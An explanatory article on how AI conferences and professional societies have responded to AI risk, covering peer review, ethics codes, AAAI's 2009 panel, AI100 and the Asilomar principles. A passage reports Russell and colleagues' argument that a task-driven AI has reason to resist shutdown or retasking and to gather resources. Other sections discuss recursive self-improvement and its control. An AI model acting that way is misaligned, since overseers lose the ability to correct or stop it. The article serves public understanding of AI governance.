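# How AI Conferences and Professional Societies Have Responded to AI Risk

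## What can a conference or professional society do about AI risk?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers judge papers before accepting them. Many also belong to professional societies, which run conferences and issue ethics codes, technical standards and policy statements. Neither conferences nor societies make laws or decide which AI systems go on sale. Since 2008, both have tried to address concerns about harm from AI through study panels, lists of principles, ethics codes, compulsory statements on the effects of research, ethics review of papers and public declarations. How much each measure can achieve depends on what the conference or society controls, which is mostly publication and membership.

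### Two kinds of concern

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Writers also call the last two existential risk. An example would be an AI system that acts against people's interests once they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

Near-term ethics concerns are about harms from AI already in use, such as unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation and surveillance. A typical example is software that recognises faces in a crowd, which lets the police track people without their consent. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) lists facial and voice recognition among the most common sources of ethical problems in the papers reviewed.

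Concerns about current AI tools and about catastrophic risk overlap. Chemists already use AI to search for new drugs, and a model that can avoid poisonous molecules can also be used to find them. Research ethics has long covered this kind of problem as "dual use", meaning that the same work can serve good and harmful ends. But a chemical weapon could also kill on a catastrophic scale, so a code of ethics for publishing such work is relevant to both concerns, whichever one its drafters had in mind.

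### Who runs these bodies, and whom they can bind

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, has three leading conferences. They are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (short for International Conference on Learning Representations). Papers at these conferences matter as much in machine learning as journal articles do in many other sciences. Universities and companies look for them when they hire, so a rejection can seriously hurt a doctoral student's job prospects.

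*Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026) lists fifteen officers and members of the California foundation that runs NeurIPS. Eight give a company as their affiliation, and four of them work at Google or Google DeepMind. The other seven are at universities and research institutes. A separate society runs ICML, and the board listed in ICML (2022) included both elected members and people who had recently chaired the conference. Yann LeCun, then at both New York University and Facebook AI Research, was president on ICLR's board for May 2021 to May 2022. A rule aimed at industrial research would therefore need support from people whom the industry pays, though this doesn't prove that board members protect their employers.

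Boards look after the institution, while program chairs, the researchers who run paper selection in a given year, set most of the rules that authors encounter. The chairs can change a great deal at short notice. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR announced a limit of 20 papers per author and one paper for newcomers.

The professional societies are older and broader than the conferences. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the scholarly society for AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers all of computing, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers electrical engineering and much of computing. Each society's members elect its president. All three also run conferences, so they have some authority over both their members and anyone who submits a paper. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have authority only over people who submit,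 review or attend. None of the six has authority over an engineer at an AI company who joins no society and doesn't submit to, review for or attend a conference.

### Accepting and rejecting papers

Researchers want acceptance most from a conference, and the conference decides whom to accept through peer review. Under the rules of NeurIPS (2026), authors upload an anonymous paper of at most nine pages with a paper checklist of questions on method, transparency and ethics. Reviewers say which papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign the papers. The process is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Each reviewer grades the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, then gives an overall score from 1 to 6. The authors reply and the reviewers discuss. An area chair responsible for a batch of papers recommends a decision,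 a senior area chair compares recommendations across batches, and the program chairs make the final decision.

The guidance reserves the two highest overall scores for papers with no "unaddressed ethical considerations". Reviewers can also flag a paper for a separate review by ethics reviewers, who can advise but cannot reject it. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific merit, and the rules limit this to extreme cases.

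Catching dangerous research through peer review depends first on a reviewer noticing it among thousands of submissions. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 papers that year and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), with 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of its 19,525 submissions (27.4%). The NeurIPS chairs admitted that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced people, and that they had time to check many of the odd-looking decisions by hand but not all.

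### Ethics codes

A code of ethics sets out the conduct a body expects of authors or members. The NeurIPS code covers the treatment of research subjects and data, and eight areas of possible social harm: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, environment, human rights, and bias. It contains few flat prohibitions. NeurIPS will not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it bars work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. For most of the rest, authors have to "consider" a harm or "communicate" about it. Loss of control is not among the eight areas. An author could read it into the safety item, which covers foreseeable ways the technology might injure or kill people, including through side effects, but the code doesn't require that reading.

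NeurIPS's penalties are heavier than the wording suggests. It can reject the paper, or withdraw its status as a publication years later. It can also remove the offender from the reviewing system, impose sanctions at future meetings, and report the person to their employer and to other conferences. For a young academic, those reports could do more harm than the rejection.

Conferences do punish people, but mostly for reasons other than the risks of their research. Bengio and colleagues reported that the NeurIPS program chairs rejected one of 9,122 submissions on ethical grounds in 2021. In 2025 NeurIPS overturned decisions in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. In 2026 ICLR threw out 779 submissions for breaking procedural or content rules. Some of these cited works that do not exist, an error the chairs traced to authors' use of large language models (AI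 systems that generate text). ICLR also banned community members who colluded, made threats or harassed others after reviewers' names leaked. These figures come from different years and different rules, so they do not give a ratio. Still, the contrast is easy to explain, because a chair can look up a reference and find that it is fake, but two sensible reviewers may disagree about whether a method will do harm in five years.

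A society's code of ethics applies to its members, and the most a society can do to a member is expel them. Expulsion is a much weaker threat than losing a medical licence, because a doctor without a licence has to stop practising. Neither ACM nor IEEE licenses anyone to write software, so an expelled programmer can keep working.

### Standards, panels, statements and new venues

IEEE also writes technical standards, which specify how a product should work or how an organisation should build it. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it. Manufacturers follow IEEE's best-known standard, the basis of Wi-Fi, with little need for enforcement, because a device that ignores it cannot connect to other Wi-Fi devices. A system that ignores an ethics or safety standard may work and sell just as well, so the company loses out only if someone else has required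 compliance.

A study panel is a group of researchers whom a society asks to examine a question and report. In an early example on AI risk, AAAI's president commissioned a study in 2008–09 whose remit included "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". A panel can get people to consider a subject they had thought beneath them, and it can recommend guidelines, but nobody has to follow them. Public statements have even less force, since a society may call for a law or a change of practice and a company that disagrees can carry on as before. Both rely on the standing of the people who sign them, which carries some weight with legislators and journalists, who cannot easily judge the technical claims themselves.

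A society can also found a new venue, which gives a neglected subject its own reviewers and publications. ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, FAccT (2026), received a record 985 full papers in its ninth year, up from 812 the year before. AAAI and ACM jointly run another, on AI, ethics and society. The weakness of this approach is that researchers with no interest in these subjects are free to stay away, so the people whose work raises the concern may never meet the people who study it. Those who do submit must follow the venue's rules, which at FAccT in 2026 included a new requirement to state how they had used generative AI.

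### What lies out of reach

A company can train and release a model without submitting a paper to anyone. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022 with a blog post, and conference program chairs had no say in the release. Even when a company does submit a paper, the researchers have usually built the system and run the experiments before a reviewer reads it.

Rejection also doesn't keep a paper from the public. NeurIPS lets authors post preprints, versions of a paper put online before or during review, partly, it says, because getting work to other scientists promptly is valuable. After a rejection, authors can also publish the paper under their own names on the website where it was reviewed. This is harmless if the paper has a flawed proof, but if it contains instructions for some dangerous capability, rejection would deny the authors credit while leaving the instructions online.

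Conferences also need the consent of the people they govern. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would refuse papers from researchers at any institution under US sanctions, because its California foundation had to comply with US law. Until then it had barred only those on a single Treasury list, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. Baptista reported for Reuters that the China Association for Science and Technology then stopped taking applications for money to attend, and that NeurIPS withdrew the rule the same day, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and apologised. Some Chinese scientists still turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The dispute was not about AI risk, but a conference that tried to forbid a popular and profitable line of research would depend on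 the same volunteers.

### The 1975 Asilomar meeting

Scientists who want their field to restrain itself often point to how biologists responded to recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different sources. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of this model, traces it to 1972, when the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed to insert genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried about what might happen if new organisms escaped from a laboratory. In 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop the experiments until they understood the hazards better. The letter led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

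In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, to decide how to lift a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that work could resume behind physical barriers to keep the organisms in, with biological barriers as a further safeguard. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines for the research it paid for. The scientists' rules therefore had a funder's money behind them, and no AI conference or society has comparable leverage over a company that pays for its own research.

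Berg credited the meeting's success to its narrow focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. Critics objected to that focus because it left the public to accept whatever the experts decided. When many of the original organisers met again twenty-five years later, in a more varied group that included philosophers, lawyers and officials, they agreed that the model no longer suited even biology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and scientists now had a commercial stake in the outcome.

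Even so, AAAI's panel on long-term futures chose Asilomar for its February 2009 meeting, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, named a set of AI principles after the site.

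## What did AAAI's 2008–09 panel conclude about loss of control?

AAAI's panel thought it unlikely that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Its chairs published that view in August 2009, in an interim report that gave almost no argument for it. They also asked for research that would matter most if the view were wrong, and by 2015 several panel members were asking for more of this research.

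### Who sat on the panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the panel in 2008 as AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist. Horvitz told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because so many people in technology were worrying aloud about intelligent machines.

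The worry went back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later called the resulting upheaval the Singularity, and the technologist Ray Kurzweil looked forward to it. AAAI cited Good and Vinge in the panel's terms of reference and promised a report on the "myths and potential realities" behind such anxieties. AAAI also asked whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain what autonomous systems do.

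The panel had 25 members, counting the chairs. They included Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell from machine learning, Sebastian Thrun, who worked on self-driving cars, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil was a member. Nearly all the members were established AI researchers, so they had the technical knowledge to judge the warnings but also an interest in a reassuring answer.

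The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe's group studied disruptive advances in the shorter term, and David Waltz's studied ethical and legal questions. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of the 25 members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

### The interim report of August 2009

Summarising the panel's discussions in AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They wrote that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on extreme outcomes and overlooked the ordinary difficulties of putting AI to use. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort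 of scientists in this realm". It hoped to turn attention to problems researchers could act on soon.

The same subgroup saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the range of possible behaviours of complex computer systems. Verifying a system means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that its behaviour stays within set limits. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a description of the different forms it might take. The chairs thought such technical work would help show how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

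Tambe's subgroup recommended work on privacy, on smoother handovers between automated systems and people, and on machines that can explain their reasoning and indicate uncertainty. It also discussed hostile uses, such as malware that studies a person over a long period and then acts in secret. The chairs knew of no such case but advised research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Waltz's subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a damaging and unforeseen decision, for example about medical treatment. It also considered machines that display emotions they do not have, and wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to join the research.

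The panel's advice on malware is hard to reconcile with its advice on loss of control. Nobody had seen either harm, yet the panel recommended preparing for the first and reassuring people about the second. A fair reason for the difference, which the chairs did not give, is that criminals and computer viruses already existed in 2009 and a machine that could redesign itself did not.

### How well did the panel support its view?

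The interim report gives no probability or time frame, and includes no poll of members or list of the works they had read. It mentions a rationale for scientists' comfort but does not explain it. Its closest thing to evidence is a comparison by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, of their meeting with the biologists' meeting of 1975. They wrote that the biologists had needed to act urgently, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its researchers openly called somewhat disappointing. The chairs said they had chosen the same site, Asilomar, mainly because it was a fabulous place to reflect, and that the only other parallel was a shared sense of social responsibility.

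Slow progress was good evidence that AI was not an emergency in 2009. It was much weaker evidence about the long term, which was the panel's subject, because an intelligence explosion would break with the earlier pace. The panel also asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and members who could not say exactly what one was could hardly have estimated its likelihood carefully. A sceptic could answer that the burden of proof lay with the people predicting one. That seems a good reason to withhold belief, but it doesn't quite justify a campaign to tell the public that an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

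The word "overall" also covered some real disagreement. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, discussed the Singularity that summer with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who described the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected people first to find computers easy to talk to. Later would come an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same again. He would not commit to a date, but he thought it could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. (Fortnow disagreed, on the ground that human thought is beyond any computer.)

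Barbara Grosz, another panel member, gave a more divided picture in her 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. She listed differences of opinion within the field about loss of control among the matters researchers had to address. Readers in 2009 would have learned more from even a rough count of panel members' opinions than from the phrase "overall skepticism".

AAAI seems never to have published a final report, which might have supplied the missing argument. In July 2009 The New York Times reported that one was due later that year, and in August the chairs wrote in their interim report that the final version had not yet come out. That sentence remained when Springer reprinted the interim report in a 2012 book. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel had the chairs' report and slides from a public briefing, but no final report.

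### How people received it

The panel first reached a wide audience through a New York Times article of the kind it had hoped to counter. The article opened with computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by their own field and debating limits on research, and it included a photograph of a household robot captioned "Servant now, master later?" Further down, it reported that the researchers generally discounted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across most tasks, and were more concerned about criminals, lost jobs and robots that kill autonomously. Mitchell said the meeting had made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of data that others collect on people's private lives. Horvitz did raise the idea of doing some research in a high-security laboratory, a precaution that would suit a much graver danger.

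People who took superintelligence seriously had a different objection. One reader of the interim report later complained online that they had found nothing from AAAI to justify its position, which was a fair complaint judging by the published record.

The 2012 reprint of AAAI's report came with two replies. The computer scientist Itamar Arel thought the panel's caution reflected the field's frustration at its lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, perhaps from brain-inspired methods such as deep learning, and warned that dismissing the more extreme scenarios might prove a historic mistake. Vinge's reply was milder, although the panel had doubted his best-known prediction. He agreed with the panel's emphasis on collaboration between people and machines, and called better tools for it the most important measure for a good outcome.

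### Why opinion had shifted by 2015

By 2013, the subject was already returning to AI's own conferences. That year Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, chaired a session called "What If We Succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Bryson, one of the speakers, wrote in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013) that the others included a former AAAI president and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risk. She remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial".

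In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the panel had felt AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Since then, he said, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computers were at last beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades developing planning and reasoning methods that assumed this input was available, and now they could connect those methods to the world.

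Deep learning accounted for much of the faster progress. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it had needed vastly more data and computing power, and many researchers had given up on it. Selman noted that nobody had predicted its success. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also spending more than the field had ever seen. The panel's published case for calm had relied on slow progress, and one of its chairs was now reporting that progress had sped up in a way its experts had not foreseen, though this was not a new argument about whether people could control a very capable machine.

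Selman found no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments, but AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones and still be unable to restrict the face recognition and navigation technology that the drones use. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on behaviour or as separate AI modules that monitor a running system.

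In 2015 at least eight of the panel's 25 members were among the early signatories of an open letter calling for such research, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as were Arel and Vinge. Russell's name came first, followed by Thomas Dietterich, a panel member who was by then AAAI's president, then Horvitz and Selman. AAAI's magazine printed the letter, which nearly 7,000 people had signed by press time. A sceptic could accept most of the letter, because it called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone expected either.

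The accompanying paper, which has the same title and first appeared in the magazine that year, was more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) discussed AI that could surpass people in most cognitive tasks, and argued that the chance of building it need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in safety research. People insure their homes for the same reason. They warned against confident scepticism by recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Examples of failed optimism are just as easy to find, and AI has many. The insurance argument still holds because it requires only uncertainty, but it justifies only a modest investment.

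Russell and colleagues also explained how loss of control might happen. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or given a new task, since either would stop it from finishing. It has a similar reason to gather resources. They wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. They cited a 2007 talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for this argument, so it was available to the panel two years before Asilomar, but the interim report contains no answer to it.

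The three authors presented their agenda as a continuation of the panel's work and quoted its recommendations on verification and on defining an intelligence explosion. They also quoted the panel's scepticism about such an explosion, but replaced its scepticism about large-scale loss of control with an ellipsis. This makes the panel's position look closer to theirs than it was.

### Dietterich and Horvitz's reply to the alarm

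Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) gave the fullest account of the more cautious view that October in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published in the ACM's magazine. Unlike the interim report, the article gave a technical reason for this view. They wrote that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. For many problems, the work grows so fast that no realistic computer could solve large cases exactly.

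These limits also apply to human brains, and people manage with approximate answers. The limits may rule out unbounded improvement, but they don't show that machines must stop anywhere near the human level. The two authors acknowledged that nobody had explored the question formally and that self-improvement might still bring "significant jumps in competencies".

The panel judged the risk of losing control "very small and far in the future" but wanted computer scientists to keep investigating it. More usefully, it pointed out that control can fail without superintelligence. An autonomous system that runs financial markets or machines that synthesise biological molecules could be dangerous without being especially intelligent.

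Their priorities were software errors, cyberattacks, machines taking instructions too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. As an example of an instruction taken too literally, they imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car driving at 125 mph. They observed that many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on this mistake. If so, some research on near-term failures would also reduce catastrophic risk, and dividing the subject among separate subgroups, as the panel did, looks less natural than it did in 2009.

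### The One Hundred Year Study

The panel's most lasting product is a series of reports from Stanford University. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the panel had raised more questions than one meeting could settle, and proposed a programme, now known as AI100, that would convene a new study panel every five years. Loss of control was one of his 18 suggested topics. He asked how it might happen and what research could make it less likely, and added that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Under another topic, he worried that such anxiety could slow or shut down valuable research. The memo leaves the question of risk open but keeps the panel's concern with calming the public.

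AI100's first study panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. Five of the panel's 17 members, including its chair, Peter Stone, had served on AAAI's panel, as had four of the seven people on the committee that oversaw the study. The report covered life in a typical North American city, in eight areas such as transport, healthcare and education. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because no machine had long-term goals of its own or was likely to acquire them soon. It also said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

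The first statement covers the years to 2030, while the second has no time limit and goes further than the 2009 panel's "low likelihood". However, a "race of superhuman robots" is the film version of the idea, and is easier to dismiss than the version Russell and his co-authors had described a year earlier. The authors also warned that public fear could slow AI down or drive it underground, delaying work on making it safe.

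Later reports appeared in 2021 and 2026. In *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presented the 2021 report as a turn towards everyday uses and abuses of the technology. The third report came out on 10 November 2026, under a standing committee chaired by Sheila McIlraith, who had been at Asilomar in 2009. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report* that it found limits to further progress from building ever larger models, and found that the public had had little say in AI's development. In a notice in *Inside the AI Index* (2026), HAI highlighted battlefield targeting and synthetic media, and described AI as a technology that had "outrun both expectations and governance".

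## How were the 2017 Asilomar principles agreed, and what do they commit anyone to?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 statements about how people should develop AI, and they bind nobody. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) drew them up at a conference in January 2017. FLI is an advocacy organisation, not a professional society, and researchers do not join it or elect its leaders. It also issued the 2015 open letter, which many members of AAAI's panel signed.

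AI researchers were still closely involved. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a scientific organising committee of seven: Horvitz and Selman, who chaired AAAI's panel; Russell; Peter Norvig of Google; Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence; an economist; and a physicist. At least five members of AAAI's panel attended: Boden, Dietterich, Mitchell, Ng and Selman. The principles are therefore fair evidence of what many prominent researchers would endorse, but not of any society's position.

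### Who attended

Attendance was probably about 160. Blue and Hogan put it at over 1,000, which FLI's own records show is far too high. The caption to the group photograph and a list of people missing from the photograph cover 157 people, including one FLI could not identify. A few speakers, such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, are on the programme but in neither the caption nor the list.

The invited attendees included AI researchers, technology executives, economists, philosophers, lawyers and an actor. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, then a scientist at OpenAI and later head of Anthropic. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, helped pay for the event and spoke at it. Many of the researchers held FLI grants and had spent the previous two days presenting the work those grants funded.

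Some academics were still embarrassed by safety research at the time. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by an attendee, describes a talk on "breaking the taboo". The speaker told of a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor had been hiding the same interest from everyone else.

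### How the drafting worked

The Future of Life Institute wanted to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision for AI. According to its article *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its staff began by reading reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They reduced the list to a set of principles by looking for overlaps. Before the meeting, they surveyed attendees and revised the list heavily in response.

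At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They added several principles, reworded others, and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one. FLI then asked all attendees which versions they supported, and kept a principle only if at least 90% of them supported it.

A threshold that high favours wording that few people object to. If 160 people voted, 17 objectors were enough to defeat a sentence. Adding a number, a deadline or a named regulator would probably have lost a few more votes, so vaguer wording would tend to survive. This is an inference, because FLI's account includes neither the vote counts nor the losing versions, but the final text fits it. The principles set no deadlines or reporting requirements. They say AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", and only three of the 23 contain the word "must".

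The blogger at Slate Star Codex called most of the draft principles "generic platitudes". Some people rolled their eyes at the exercise, while people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows". The blogger thought the conference had persuaded everyone that everyone valued safety research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

Still, a high threshold makes the bolder statements more informative. One principle refers to "catastrophic or existential risks", and at least nine in ten people at the conference accepted it. AAAI's panel had given no count. The 90% figure covers FLI's guests, though, not AI researchers in general. If half of 160 voters were AI researchers and every objector came from that half, support among the researchers could have been as low as 80%.

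### What the 23 principles cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. Five principles on research issues call for beneficial AI, funding for safety research, good relations with policymakers, a culture of trust, and cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen on ethics and values cover topics such as explaining the causes of harm, privacy, shared prosperity, human control, and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five are on "longer-term issues".

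More of the principles address near-term ethics concerns than catastrophic risk. But the selection is odd, because one principle covers AI systems used in court and two cover personal data, while none mentions discrimination or bias. The closest any comes is a general call for AI to be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity.

### Principles 19 to 21

Principle 19 is advice about forecasting: because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Someone can accept this without believing that superintelligence is possible, let alone close. Flatly asserting that machines will never surpass people would violate the principle. The AI100 panel had come close to doing so four months earlier, when it called a race of superhuman robots probably impossible. Principle 19 doesn't rule out certainty that superintelligence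 will arrive, though that is an equally strong assumption.

Researchers had very different reasons for agreeing with the principle. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, interpreted it as advice to plan as though AI had no upper limit, which goes further than the wording. Stefano Ermon of Stanford thought the future was so hard to predict that it was better to be cautious. Guruduth Banavar of IBM didn't want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", which is closer to enthusiasm than to caution. Rossi, also at IBM, was thinking of AI that helps people make better decisions.

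Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but told Conn that this one bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and so distracted people from bigger and nearer problems such as job losses. One reply is that the principle contains no date. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville gave another, pointing out that cryptographers routinely plan for the worst case without expecting it. He said AI researchers who did the same would "still be in great shape" if they turned out to be wrong.

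Yampolskiy's conclusion is too quick, because money and attention spent on a danger that never comes can't be spent on other problems, as Weld complained. But Weld also said he worried more about a terrorist programming an AI system "to kill all Americans" than about a system deciding to do so by itself. Such an attack would be a catastrophe by any definition, so he was objecting to fears about loss of control, and to the idea that it was imminent, rather than to concern about catastrophic risk in general.

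According to principle 20, advanced AI could bring about "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and people should plan for it with matching care and resources. The word "could" makes the prediction hard to dispute. The recommendation doesn't specify who should plan or how much to spend, so only complete neglect would clearly violate it. FLI still accused developers of falling short in its 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. It quoted principle 20 and, as Blue and Hogan recount, complained that nobody was planning at that level.

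Principle 21 covers risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and calls for efforts to reduce them that are "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, asked the philosopher Patrick Lin, another signatory, about this principle. Lin imagined a disaster that would affect everyone on Earth but had a probability of only 0.000001%.

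If a disaster with a one in 100 million chance of happening would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 lives, which might justify a small research programme. Counting 10 quadrillion future people who would never be born raises the expected loss to about 100 million lives, and almost any expense looks reasonable. The principle doesn't specify which count to use, which shows why Lin was uneasy. He added that people may reach different conclusions depending on whether they judge a risk by its probability, by the damage or by the two multiplied together.

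A laboratory would break principle 21 if it believed it was running a serious risk of catastrophe and did nothing about it, but a laboratory that thought the risk was practically zero could comply by doing almost nothing. Most of AAAI's panel could therefore have signed the principle in 2009 without changing their views on loss of control.

### Principle 22 and AI that builds AI

Principle 22 is the closest of the five to a rule. Under it, AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". A system improves itself recursively when each improved version makes the next improvement. Building such a system with no special precautions would clearly breach the principle. But the principle does not specify what counts as strict or who decides, so a company could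 write its own measures and judge its own compliance.

Some developers now aim to build self-improving AI. Clune, a researcher at one such company, Recursive, gives reasons for doing so in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Clune accepts that the risks are real but thinks that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, that the benefits will probably outweigh the harms, and that the best course is to help make it safe. Clune also hopes that self-improvement can itself make AI development safer.

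AI built for this purpose falls under principle 22. The principle calls for control measures, so careful intentions alone do not satisfy it. To judge whether Recursive complied, an outsider would have to know what tests a new version must pass before it can modify the next, and who has the power to stop the process. The argument that such AI is inevitable also makes strict control harder to maintain, because a developer who expects a rival to build the same thing anyway has a reason to reject any safeguard that causes much delay.

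Academic researchers can easily conclude that the principle doesn't apply to them yet. Foom reported that the organisers of an ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement had barely mentioned safety in their proposal or on their website. Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, the workshop's main contact, agreed that they could make the emphasis on safety clearer, since nobody wants AI to get out of control. But Zhuge thought the research was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. Holding a workshop doesn't break any principle, but researchers who think their methods are too weak to be dangerous will publish them freely, and can't take them back if the methods turn out to be stronger than expected.

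Large laboratories are a harder case, because they can use general-purpose models to write code and run experiments for the next models. A laboratory could argue that it designed its model to assist programmers, not to improve itself, and that people still decide what to train. Principle 22 would then not apply, even if each model made the next one arrive sooner. A stricter reader would treat the laboratory and its models together as a system that improves itself, and would expect tighter controls as people did less of the work. The stricter reading makes better sense of the principle, since rapid improvement is dangerous whether or not anyone designed a model for it, but the words "designed to" support the laboratory's reading.

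### Principle 23

Principle 23 says that people should develop superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not one state or organisation. Lin thought it was perhaps the most ambitious of the 23, and asked whose ethics developers would follow if people had no common ethics. The people who approved the principle were poorly placed to answer on behalf of all humanity. Slate Star Codex described them as mostly Americans and Europeans, who realised at the conference that they had few contacts among AI researchers in China or Russia.

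Principle 23 restricts the purpose for which superintelligence is developed. A government that openly sought it to dominate other countries would break the principle, but a company that sincerely hoped to benefit everyone would not, even if it had no idea how to control what it was building. FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence goes much further, calling for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Those conditions are also disputable, but a developer cannot meet them through good intentions alone.

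### What signing meant

By June 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers had signed the principles, along with 3,923 other people. The Future of Life Institute's website still showed the same total, 5,720, more than two years later. The signatories include Hassabis, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Jeff Dean of Google. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed them. But these leaders signed as individuals, and their signatures don't commit their employers to anything.

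The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described the principles as "aspirational goals" and material for discussion, and the institute acknowledged in 2018 that the principles set up no enforceable policies. Lin signed because he thought they distilled the many lists that other bodies were publishing. He considered norms "much better than nothing", but said that if they were the primary line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

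### Bill Hibbard's case for transparency

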